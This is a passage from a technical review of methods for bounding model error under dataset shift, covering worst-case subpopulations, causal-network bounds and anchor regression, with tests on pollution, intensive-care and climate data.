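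But the search can miss the worst shift, even when the estimate for the shift it finds is accurate. At a limit of 10, the combined procedure gives an estimate of 62.5%, but reweighting found shifts within the same limit with a true accuracy of 59.6%, so 62.5% is not a guaranteed minimum. The artificial faces also followed the assumed causal diagram exactly, which real photographs wouldn't.

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, used the 2022 method as a baseline for finding the worst-case result of a policy that chooses an action for each person, such as how to encourage a particular citizen to vote. They report that the method can't assess a policy other than the one that produced the data, because it would have to list every possible action in every combination of circumstances.

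Their alternative uses a structural equation for each uncertain variable, with an upper and lower limit on every coefficient. An optimiser then finds the worst combination of coefficients within those limits. They set the limits by fitting equations to separate groups, such as the cities in a Michigan voting experiment. Where both methods applied, theirs estimated the worst case slightly better. Their method also depends on a correct list of each variable's causes, and its estimates became more variable as the researchers added more errors to the causal diagram.

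### Worst-case subpopulations

To use parametric shifts, an evaluator needs some idea of how testing might change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, ask for less. The evaluator lists the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, the variables that may change, and a share s of the population. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss:

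$$\sup_h\; \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}[h\,\ell] \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{fixed variables}] = s .$$

Here h is the probability of keeping a record, and it may depend only on the fixed and changeable variables. The constraint keeps the same share of patients at each value of the fixed variables. If disease status is fixed and testing may change, the worst subpopulation has the same proportion of sick patients as the full population, but a different pattern of testing.

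In the laboratory example, the method first keeps the untested sick patients and the tested healthy ones, because the model does worst on them.

| Share s | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 34% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 53% |
| Below 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 16% |

The last row shows the absurd policy that Thams and colleagues object to. Even at s = 0.5, doctors test healthy patients more often than sick ones. The evaluator can only adjust s, so they can't rule out these policies and still allow a large general fall in testing.

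Still, the method has advantages, and Thams and colleagues themselves call the two approaches complementary. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the form of the shift, so the search can find a weakness nobody thought to describe. If a model does well even on the worst subpopulation, the result is more reassuring because the set includes absurd policies. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) adds that the idea is easy to explain to regulators and business leaders, and that it covers overlapping groups without a list of them. It also concedes that the answer may be too conservative.

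Subbaswamy and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, which is unusual for a worst-case estimate. Their estimator needs two auxiliary models, one for the expected loss and one for the cutoff above which a record belongs to the worst subpopulation. They prove that the intervals are valid in large samples even if the auxiliary models are flexible machine-learning models, provided they are accurate enough. The worst case is harder to estimate when the subpopulation's share s is small. The standard error grows like 1/s, and the auxiliary models may smooth over high losses in rare groups, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

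They tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency department records. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a lab test change. The first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, while a second hospital in the same network, with a similar patient population, ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had a 23% ordering rate at a share of s = 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimated worst case for that share, and well within the 95% interval.

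That result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two related hospitals. Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Only 2.1% of patients in the dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be about 98% accurate.

In the worst subpopulations, the link between having sepsis and being tested weakened as s fell. The model is therefore likely to do worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively, although even doubling the testing rate did little harm.

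### The shifting variable must be on record

Tests based on parametric shifts and worst-case subpopulations both compare patients with different values of the shifting variable, so the evaluation data must include that variable even if the model never uses it. For example, the face classifier's only input was pixels, but the evaluators had a record of which faces were bald.

To test a model against a shift in a hidden cause such as access to care, a hospital would have to survey the patients in its evaluation sample. It could do this once, for a few thousand people, even if the developer had no such data for training. Using a noisy proxy instead would weaken the shift being tested and make the model look safer than it is. In the lab-result case, with a proxy of reliability 0.5 and a rise of 1.5 in A, the estimated error of ordinary least squares would be 1.64 instead of 2.06.

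The records must also include the reasons for the change in behaviour. Suppose doctors order tests for patients who look ill but don't record how ill they look. The tested patients in the data are then sicker than their records suggest. If a new hospital tests everyone, its results will be milder than the reweighted data imply. Subbaswamy and colleagues say informally that a causal interpretation requires the fixed variables to be sufficient to adjust for common causes of the shifting variable and the things it affects.

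Neither method can assess situations that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department.

### Bounds proved from a causal network

The results so far are estimates from a sample. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) instead calculates limits that hold with certainty, given a complete model of how the data arise. The model is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a causal diagram and a table for each variable. Each variable has a few possible values, and its table gives the probability of each one for every combination of its causes' values.

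The laboratory example shows the main idea. The error rate is a sum over sick and healthy patients, and within each group it is an average over tested and untested patients. If the testing policy may change in any way, replace each of those averages with the larger of its two values:

½ · max(0.07, 1) + ½ · max(0.69, 0) = 0.845.

No testing policy can raise the error rate above this limit. In this case the limit is exact, because testing only the healthy patients produces that error rate.

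For a larger network, Wang and colleagues combine the network and the model's decision rule into an arithmetic circuit, a calculation made of sums and products. The decision rule must have a logical form, which is possible for random forests and some neural networks. The algorithm then goes through the circuit once, replacing each sum over the values of a variable that may shift with a maximum.

The result is a valid upper limit, but it can be higher than the true worst case because the algorithm may base its choices on information that isn't available to the real mechanism. Suppose doctors can't tell who is sick, so they must test everyone at the same rate. The true worst case is then a 50% error rate, which occurs when they test nobody. But if the circuit separates sick from healthy patients before it reaches the testing decision, the algorithm picks the worst choice for each group and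 returns 84.5% again.

To check how loose a proved upper limit on error is, Wang and colleagues search for a harmful shift. They change one row of one probability table at a time, as long as the probability of an error keeps rising. The true worst case must be at least as bad as any shift they find. In one test, six variables of a car-insurance network could shift, which allowed about 10³⁶ combinations of extreme changes. The search found a shift with a false-negative rate of 32.8%, and the proved upper limit was 34.3%. In several tests on a medical network, the two numbers were identical.

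In another example, an insurer uses a classifier to predict whether a customer's medical claim will be expensive, based on age, driving history and type of car. In the network, 2.5% of cases are false negatives, meaning expensive claims that the classifier predicted would be cheap. Customers might change their behaviour to get lower premiums, or hide past accidents.

| What customers can change | Limit on false negatives | Limit on expensive claims |
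|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Reported driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Type of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

If customers can alter their driving history, the classifier may miss every expensive claim, because it predicts a cheap claim whenever the recorded history is "none", whatever the other features are. Cushioning isn't one of the classifier's inputs, so changing it can't make an expensive claim look cheap. Worse cushioning instead causes more expensive injuries, and the classifier misses some of them.

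These limits let the chosen mechanisms change in any way, including implausible ones such as testing only healthy patients. Wang and colleagues define the problem for any set of plausible changes, but their algorithms restrict which mechanisms may change and which causes those mechanisms may respond to, not how far the probabilities move.

The network may include hidden causes that no evaluation record contains, but someone has to supply their probabilities. The proof relies on every probability outside the shifting mechanisms being correct. If 60% of patients in the laboratory example are sick instead of the assumed 50%, testing only the healthy ones gives an error rate of 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.69 = 0.876, above the proved limit of 0.845. Wang and colleagues leave uncertainty about these probabilities to future work.

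## Do these methods help on real data?

Nearly all the evidence from real data is about whether robust models predict better than standard ones in new places, not whether their error stays below a computed limit. The gains in prediction are small for air pollution and intensive care and larger in climate science, where researchers can simulate the shift they want to guard against.

### Pollution in five Chinese cities

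Oberst and colleagues tested their method on hourly readings of fine-particle pollution, mostly from 2013 to 2015. In each of five cities, they trained linear models on three seasons and tested them on the fourth, holding out each season in turn for a total of 20 tests. The models predicted the logarithm of the pollution level from humidity, dew point, air pressure, wind and rain. Temperature was the proxy, so the robust models could use it in training but not to make predictions.

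Cross-validation chose λ = 0 in 11 of these tests and λ = 40 in the other nine. The table gives the results for those nine.

| Model | Mean squared error | Tests with a lower error than least squares | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.537 | – | – | – |
| Least squares with temperature as a feature | 0.536 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| Least squares with the test season's average temperature filled in | 0.569 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.150 |
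| Anchor regression | 0.531 | 6 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Targeted anchor regression | 0.525 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Anchor regression reduced the mean error by about 1% and targeting by about 2%. Over all 20 tests, the mean fell from 0.457 to 0.454 with anchor regression and to 0.450 with targeting. These gains are too small to notice in a forecast. In the nine tests, a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 2.1 with or without protection. But protection barely increased the error in the tests where it didn't help.

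The targeted model had an advantage because the researchers gave it the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. A real forecaster wouldn't know these in advance but could estimate them well from past years, which might not be possible for access to healthcare. The extra information doesn't explain the whole gain, though. Least squares with the test season's average temperature filled in had some of the same information and did worse than ignoring temperature. Filling in the average treats every hour of the season as if it had that temperature, while targeting also allows for the variation around it.

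The largest gains came in Beijing's summer. For that season, anchor regression put more weight on humidity and dew point, while targeting put less weight on them and lowered the intercept from 4.087 to 3.885, which reduces predicted pollution in average weather by about 18%. Humidity and dew point together largely determine temperature, which may be why adding temperature as a feature made so little difference.

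The experiment is a weak test of the two-proxy method. The researchers made two noisy copies of temperature, each with a reliability ratio of 0.9. At that ratio and λ = 40, a single proxy already covers a 37-fold rise in the second moment rather than a 41-fold one, so a second proxy has little to correct. The mean error was 0.531 with either one copy or two. Targeting depended slightly more on the noise, with errors of 0.529 for one copy and 0.526 for two. The researchers generated the noise themselves, so they knew it was independent. The experiment therefore couldn't address the harder question of whether two real proxies have unrelated errors.

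### Intensive care

The largest test of anchor regression so far is the intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026. It covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The databases differ in equipment, treatment policies and patients. One comes from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, and another includes only patients with a suspected infection.

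The researchers predicted blood creatinine 24 hours ahead and blood lactate 4 hours ahead, along with the related emergencies, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. They used three databases that they expected to be very different (the two Chinese ones and one from the Chicago area) only for testing. For each of the other six, they trained on the remaining five. The anchor was usually the database a patient came from.

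Besides linear models, they used anchor boosting, which applies the anchor penalty to boosted decision trees. For a numerical outcome, it works as follows.

1. Predict the overall average for every patient.
2. Take each patient's current error and add λ times the average error in that patient's database.
3. Fit a small tree to these adjusted errors. It sorts the patients into at most eight groups.
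4. Calculate a correction for each group, choosing the corrections that together minimise the anchor objective.
5. Add a tenth of each correction to the predictions, then go back to step 2. The standard model repeats this for 1,000 trees.

Suppose λ = 3 and a database's average error is 0.1. An error of 0.2 for a patient in that database then counts as 0.5, and an error of −0.2 counts as 0.1. The trees therefore concentrate on errors that a whole database shares. Without the exact calculation in step 4, the algorithm failed to converge when 1 + λ was 50 or more, even with a tiny step size.

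The theorem doesn't cover trees, so λ in anchor boosting is only a tuning parameter that may or may not improve predictions. Setting it to 3 doesn't guarantee protection against a fourfold rise in any quantity.

The penalty often helped. For creatinine, it reduced anchor boosting's squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. For linear anchor regression, the reduction was 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. For acute kidney injury, a score for predicting rare events improved by about 1% in some databases and by 4% in the children's hospital. These are the gains possible with a well-chosen λ, which the researchers found by plotting the test results against λ. A hospital without its own outcome data couldn't choose λ this way.

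### What is a 1% gain worth?

Londschien and colleagues expressed these gains as numbers of patients. They trained models on growing samples of patients from the target hospital alone and counted how many were needed to match the model trained elsewhere. In several databases, matching the anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the same model without the penalty. This was true for the Boston and multi-hospital American databases even where the gain in squared error looked negligible.

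A small gain can be equivalent to adding so many patients because, once a model has data on thousands of patients, cutting its error by another 1% may require doubling the sample. At the children's hospital, data from fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the outside models for creatinine. Each additional patient still helps a lot at that stage, so the largest percentage gain was equivalent to adding relatively few patients.

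This comparison also shows when a hospital should stop relying on a model built elsewhere. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. With fewer local patients than that, refitting the outside model usually worked best. Refitting keeps each tree's grouping of patients but uses local data to update the correction for each group. Only a hospital with very few local outcomes should use the outside model unchanged, which is the situation anchor regression addresses.

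Another approach has gained about as much from outside data as the anchor penalty. According to Londschien and colleagues, an earlier project trained a large general-purpose model on intensive care records and found that, in a new hospital, it was as useful as data from several thousand local patients. They also report that many other methods designed for new domains had shown little benefit in intensive care, which makes their own results a rare success.

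### Where the hospitals depart from the theory

Choosing λ was difficult. The researchers tuned it by leaving out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 0 and 3. That was reasonable for the six main databases but too small for the three unusual ones, because the tuning databases were more alike than those where the model needed protection. Any developer preparing for an unfamiliar hospital will have the same problem.

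Knowing the shift in advance may not solve it either. The linear models also had an ordinary penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. When the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger, the best value of 1 + λ fell to about a tenth. In the theorem, 1 + λ depends only on how far the cause might shift, so it shouldn't change with the weight penalty. The researchers know of no earlier work that reports or explains this effect.

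The hospitals also differed in how predictable their patients were. Differences in error between databases were much larger than the effect of the anchor penalty, and the largest errors did not always occur in the databases with the largest shifts. As with the less precise lab machine earlier, extra noise can push the error above the computed limit even if the hidden cause hasn't shifted. Unequal noise also makes it harder to tune λ for the worst case, because the hospital with the largest error may just have the least predictable patients.

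Londschien and colleagues tried several anchors, including the diagnosis codes that hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. A patient's illness and treatment affect these codes, so they violate the requirement that nothing in the model causes the anchor. The penalty still improved predictions of lactate, and the researchers conclude that the method may be more widely useful than its theory suggests.

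That seems right about predictions, but it means the results lend less support to the guarantee. If the method helps even when a central assumption is false, its success elsewhere is poor evidence that the assumption is true. With diagnosis codes as the anchor, the model could have a lower average error than the alternatives and still produce a limit that is far too low, as in the earlier example of clinics opened where need was greatest.

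### Detecting climate change

Climate researchers have used anchor regression since at least *A direct approach to detection and attribution of climate change* (2019). They use it to work out how much of the observed warming has an external cause, such as greenhouse gases, and how much comes from slow natural swings in the oceans and atmosphere. They first estimate a fingerprint, a map of weights. Multiplying the temperature at each location by its weight and adding up the results then gives an estimate of the externally caused warming.

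Researchers learn the weights from climate simulations, which may underestimate natural variability. A natural swing in the real world could then look like an external effect. Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming*, addressed this by running anchor regression with natural variability as the anchor. They used climate models with several simulations each. Averaging a model's simulations gives the externally caused part of the warming, and what remains in each simulation is mostly natural variability. The anchor is therefore available in the training data, although nobody can measure it directly in the real world.

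The fingerprints were trained on climate models with low natural variability and tested on models with high variability. The error in the estimated 40-year trend rose by 72% to 79% for traditional measures and by 35% to 43% for anchor regression. Anchor regression also had the lowest error on the high-variability models. Its fingerprint has negative weights in parts of the North Atlantic, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, where slow natural swings are strong, so a swing that warms these regions along with the rest of the world partly cancels out.

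The researchers then applied the fingerprints to observed temperatures from 1980 to 2019, when the world warmed by about 0.76°C. Using each climate model's natural variability in turn, they calculated the smallest share of the warming that must have had an external cause, at 95% confidence.

| Natural variability taken from | Traditional measures | Anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| A typical climate model | At least 76% | At least 85% |
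| The most variable climate model | As little as 10% | At least about 56% |

The main conclusion, that external factors caused most of the warming, holds for every climate model tested, while the traditional measures leave some doubt for the most variable models. Even when the standard deviation of natural variability is doubled, the typical share of warming attributed to external factors is still about 70%.

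Sippel and colleagues guarded against simulations with too little natural variability, but *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimated that the simulations had more natural variability than the observations in most regions. If so, the protection was less necessary than it seemed, though the anchor fingerprint was still about as accurate as the others on the training models. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that simulated variability often differs from real variability in structure as well as size. Sippel and colleagues concede that their method may not help if all the climate models get the patterns wrong.

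A related experiment comes closer to the theorem's conditions because the researchers controlled the anchor. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, estimated the warming influence of carbon dioxide from temperature maps while the sun's strength changed. The sun's strength varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in the training simulations and up to 25 in the test. The table gives the typical error in watts per square metre.

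| Model | Sun unchanged | Sun much stronger or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression (λ = 0) | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression (λ = 99) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The solar shift added 1.63 to the standard model's squared error and 0.21 to the anchor model's, so the penalty removed almost nine-tenths of the increase. A shift about four times as large has a second moment about 17 times as large, well within the 100-fold rise that λ = 99 allows. The method can achieve this when the developer has named the right cause, recorded it and set a generous bound.

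Székely and colleagues then tried a more realistic problem, using 102 simulations from 27 climate models. They estimated the influence of greenhouse gases, with aerosols (tiny particles that mostly cool the climate) as the anchor. Anchor regression was more robust to aerosols than standard regression, with about the same total error. The part of the error that aerosols could predict fell by half, from about 0.2 to 0.1.

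They also tested how often the method would detect an effect of greenhouse gases in simulations that had none. The average rate was 4.96%, almost exactly the intended 5%. But for two of the 27 climate models it was about 20%, and for another two about 40%. If the real climate resembled one of those four models, the method would give false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

### Comparisons with standard training

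Methods that look for stable relations across environments have done less well on broader benchmarks. One of the best known is DomainBed, a collection of image datasets in which models train on some domains and are tested on another. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed's comparison of 14 algorithms under the same conditions showed that most of the gains reported in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation.

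Recent results are more mixed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 83.8%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known method inspired by causality, looks for features with which the same predictor is best in every environment. It reached 81.1% on average and was six points behind standard training on sketches. Some newer methods for new domains beat standard training, with average accuracies of up to 87.3%.

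For tabular data, which is closer to the hospital example, the most extensive evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They tested five methods inspired by causality, including IRM, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. These methods did not improve on any of the eight tasks over standard models that used only features with a plausible causal effect on the outcome, and those standard models were no better than models that used all the features.

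In all five tasks that had features that are consequences of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. One example is using high blood pressure to predict diabetes, which makes high blood pressure more likely. This result goes against the usual causal argument that such features should be especially fragile because their relation to the outcome can change from place to place. Avoiding unstable features is also not much use if the remaining ones contain too little information. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to the clearest causes often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

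Nastl and Hardt's results are weaker evidence against anchor regression, which they didn't test, than against full invariance. Anchor regression can use any feature, and with a moderate λ it gives up only some accuracy for protection against shifts. In the lab-result case, the fully invariant weight beats ordinary least squares only if E[A²] more than triples. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. If the shifts in common benchmarks are mild, methods built for unlimited shifts should predict less accurately than standard ones.

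Two replies try to explain the results. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* gives examples of the unstable causal features mentioned earlier, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt hadn't classed as causes were stable, and the reply suggests that either the classification was wrong or there were hidden causes. In its simulation, a model that uses all the features predicts better than one that uses only the causal features as long as the non-causal features keep their relation to the outcome, and worse when that relation reverses.

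Reddy and colleagues blame hidden causes. They prove that when the distribution of a hidden cause changes, a model must use relations specific to each environment, not just invariant ones. They also recommend including features that carry information about the hidden cause, even if they neither cause the outcome nor result from it. These proxies make the relation between the features and the outcome more stable, which would explain why using all the available features works so well.

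Conference slides on the same work, *When Shifts Happen* by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, report results for the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt defined. The table shows accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

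IRM was also far behind boosted trees in the domains it had trained on, scoring 71.2% with all the features against their 85.2%. Its poor results in new domains therefore come mostly from failing to learn the task, and are weak evidence about whether the relations it found were stable.

The advice to use proxies as features fits the Puerto Rico example, where adding people's ability to speak English removed most of the loss in accuracy. But the proxy must be available whenever the model makes a prediction, and even then it may help little as a feature. In the pollution study, using temperature as a feature lowered the mean error by only 0.001, while using it in the penalty lowered the error by 0.006. A developer who can record the proxy at prediction time should try both approaches.

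### Did any guarantee hold?

In a proper test of a guarantee, the developer would choose the bound on how far the hidden cause may shift, and compute the limit on the error, before anyone sees the new data. Someone would then measure the cause in the new place to check whether the shift was within the bound, and compare the model's error there with the limit.

The pollution study had most of what is needed to test a limit computed in advance, because it had temperature records for every test season. But Oberst and colleagues compared their models with least squares instead of such a limit, and they tuned λ for prediction. In the intensive care study, the linear theorem could in principle have given a limit, but the unequal noise would have made it unreliable. Anchor boosting has no limit to check. The solar experiment controlled the size of the shift and showed a large gain, but it too made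 its comparison with another model, not with a limit.

For a hidden cause known only through proxies, none of these studies compared a limit set in advance with the error that followed. Some results come a little closer to that comparison. In one of the gene-expression experiments, researchers found that fewer than half of the test environments fell within the robustness set. In the sepsis study, the model's accuracy at a second hospital was close to the worst case that Subbaswamy and colleagues had estimated from the first hospital's data, but that estimate was for a finished model and a measured variable.

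## What can such a guarantee not promise?

In the lab-result case, the average squared error at weight 0.8 stays at or below 1.80 as long as E[A²] is at most 4. Now suppose the hospital buys a new measuring device that triples the variance of the noise in X. The developer named access to care as a cause but never thought of the device. If access also shifts as far as the developer allowed, the errors are

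weight 0.8: 0.2² · 4 + 0.8² · 3 + 1 = 3.08

weight 0.5 (ordinary least squares): 0.5² · 4 + 0.5² · 3 + 1 = 2.75.

The protected model is now worse than the other, even though access has shifted in just the way the developer planned for. It is protected because it relies more on the lab result, but this also makes it more sensitive to the lab's noise. Each additional unit of noise variance adds 0.64 to the error at weight 0.8 and 0.25 at weight 0.5, so the protected model's advantage of 0.45 disappears once the noise variance exceeds about 2.15.

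Not every omitted cause does this. Suppose an unnamed cause C, independent of everything else, raises X by x and Y by y per unit. It adds (y − bx)²E[C²] to the error of weight b. The weight 0.8 is more exposed to C than ordinary least squares only if y is less than 0.65x. The device meets this condition because it affects only X. A cause that raises the lab reading and the severity about equally, as smoking might, acts like A, so the protection extends to it.

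The developer could also name the device as a cause, allowing a noise variance of up to 3 along with E[A²] up to 4. The best weight is then 0.57 and the limit is 2.71, but if only access shifts, the error is 2.06 instead of 1.80. A longer list of causes can only raise the limit, and the developer cannot show from the training data that the list is complete.

### How often does the relation between X and Y change?

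Liu and colleagues found that changes in the relation between the features and the outcome, P(Y | X), accounted for most of the lost accuracy in most of their 169 pairs of settings. Omitted causes would matter less if this relation rarely changed. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares errors in the two settings over a common mix of feature values. The method attributes the difference in error over this mix to a change in P(Y | X), and the rest of the loss to the change in the features.

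| Prediction | Training → test | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from changed P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
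| Income | Younger → older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

The 169 pairs all had a loss of more than 8 points, so the results describe bad failures, not every move to a new place. The one natural shift over time in the table came mostly from changes in the features. A hospital that uses its model only on its own patients may therefore face less of this problem than one that sends it to other hospitals, though a single case is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also expect such changes to be less common with images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

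*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y | X) were again the most common kind of shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. For distributionally robust optimisation, the type of model and its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the robustness set. These results don't count directly against sets built from named causes, but the paper also criticises robust methods for usually relying on structural assumptions that nobody has validated on real data. That criticism applies to anchor regression too.

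It is hard to do better with the training data alone. The main difficulty, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places in census data, is that data from the training region may reveal little about the new one.

### New treatments and reactions to the model

The proof replaces A and leaves every other equation unchanged, but a new treatment changes those equations. Suppose a drug halves the effect of poor access on severity, so that Y = 0.5A + noise. When E[A²] is 4, the error at weight 0.8 is 2.00. This is over the limit, so the guarantee fails even though the drug helps patients with poor access. Ordinary least squares has an error of only 1.25 in the same case.

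Using the model can also change the equations. Suppose doctors move care towards patients with high predictions, and each patient's severity changes by half the predicted amount in the opposite direction. Severity then varies less between patients, but the error at weight 0.8 rises from 1.68 to 2.48, even with no shift in access. A developer who foresees this reaction can divide the weight by 1.5, to 0.53, which restores the limit of 1.80. If the reaction could be anything from zero to the full predicted amount, 0.53 is still the best weight, but the limit rises to 2.16.

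Research on performative prediction studies the general form of this problem using a distribution map, which gives the data distribution that would result from deploying each possible model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), an estimated map can be wrong because the sample is small or because its assumed form is wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) address a wrong form by choosing the model with the lowest worst-case error over a set of maps around the best guess. They prove that this model approximates the true optimum even when the best guess is wrong. The developer still has to judge how wrong the guess might be, just as they have to judge the bound on A.

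A harmful reaction to a model's predictions can leave the model's error unchanged. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones.

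Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, half have fast-growing ones, and everyone used to get radiotherapy. Survival was 60% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones, and the model predicts exactly these rates. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 30%, so a fifth of them die who would have lived with radiotherapy. The average squared error is still 0.245, because a prediction of 50% is equally far off whether the patient lives or dies. Any limit on squared error that held before therefore still holds, and the score for ranking patients by risk even improves, from 0.55 to 0.65.

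Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has changed nothing. So even if a model's error stays as low as the developer said it would, that is not evidence that patients have benefited.

The opposite problem occurs when a model helps. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond in time, the blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

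Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomised trials in which some hospitals or units use the model and others don't. The trials measure the effect on patients directly, but they can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end. They also suggest predicting what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. This fits a robustness guarantee better, because if Y means severity under usual care, doctors' reactions no longer change what Y means. But nobody observes that Y for patients who received other care, so checking the error requires further causal assumptions.

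### Effects outside the observed range

A linear relation may hold well for the training patients and fail for those with much worse access. Suppose the true equation for severity is

Y = A + 0.05(A³ − 3A) + noise.

At A = 2, this adds 0.1 to the severity that the straight line gives, but at A = 4 it adds 2.6. If A is Gaussian with variance 1, only about one training patient in 16,000 is more than 4 from the average. The fitted weight is still 0.8, the training error is 1.70 instead of 1.68, and the computed limit on the error is 1.82. If the spread of access then doubles, which the robustness set allows, about one patient in 22 is that far from the average and the error is 4.29, which is above the limit.

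Ordinary least squares would do even worse, with an error of 5.82, so the protected model is still the better choice. But its limit is wrong by more than a factor of two.

The method of Thams and colleagues avoids extrapolating, so it can't predict what happens at values of A that never occur in training. Oberst and colleagues point out that results for non-linear settings need strong restrictions on the model and enough overlap between environments. A developer who expects a shift well outside the training range has to use knowledge of the disease to argue for linearity.

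### A limit computed from a sample

The theorem uses true averages, which the developer has to estimate from a sample. In the lab-result case with weight 0.8, if everything is Gaussian and the hospital has recorded A for n patients, the standard error of the computed limit is about 3.1/√n, or 0.31 with 100 patients and 0.10 with 1,000. A developer with 1,000 patients should add about 0.16 to the limit to be 95% sure of not understating it, and more if A is known only through noisy proxies.

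Computing the limit on the same patients used to fit the weights adds a bias, because fitting picks weights that suit those patients. With 50 features and 500 patients, the training error of ordinary least squares understates the fitted model's real error in the same region by about a fifth. Computing the limit on patients left out of the fitting removes this bias. This is easy to do, but it deals only with sampling error, so it doesn't help if an assumption is false.

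### Groups and individual patients

The guarantee covers an average, so some groups can have much larger errors. At weight 0.8, the model underestimates the severity of patients with A = 4 by 0.8 on average, compared with 2.0 for ordinary least squares. Squared error also penalizes an underestimate as much as an overestimate of the same size, though missing a severe case may do far more harm.

The guarantee does limit the average error of a group. If a group is a share s of the population and differs from the rest only in access, its E[A²] is at most 4/s. Its average error at weight 0.8 is then at most 1.64 + 0.16/s, which is 3.24 for a tenth of the population. The corresponding limit for ordinary least squares is 11.25, so the protection helps such a group far more than it helps the average patient. If the group can also differ in other ways, such as noisier lab results, an overall average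 of 1.80 implies only that the average error for a tenth of the population is at most 18.

A developer could certify each group separately, but this takes data from each one. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much data is needed for selective predictors, which answer only when they are likely to be right and refer other cases to a person. Suppose a predictor's answers have a true error rate of 5%, and the target is at most 10%. The predictor passes the test only if one with a 10% error rate would rarely make so few errors in the sample. With a sample of 179 answers, up to 11 can be wrong, and the predictor has about an 80% chance of passing.

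Certifying 50 groups at once with the same chance of success takes 450 answers per group if the overall risk of a false certificate stays at 5%. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, that rises to 13,407. A predictor that only just meets its target therefore needs far more answers to certify than one with a comfortable margin. The certificates also hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, so although they protect groups, they don't protect against dataset shift.

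### Protecting against rare shifts

Ordinary anchor regression is inefficient against shifts that are large but rare. In Londschien's earlier example, it needed λ = 9 to cover a 3-unit shift that occurred in a tenth of the data.

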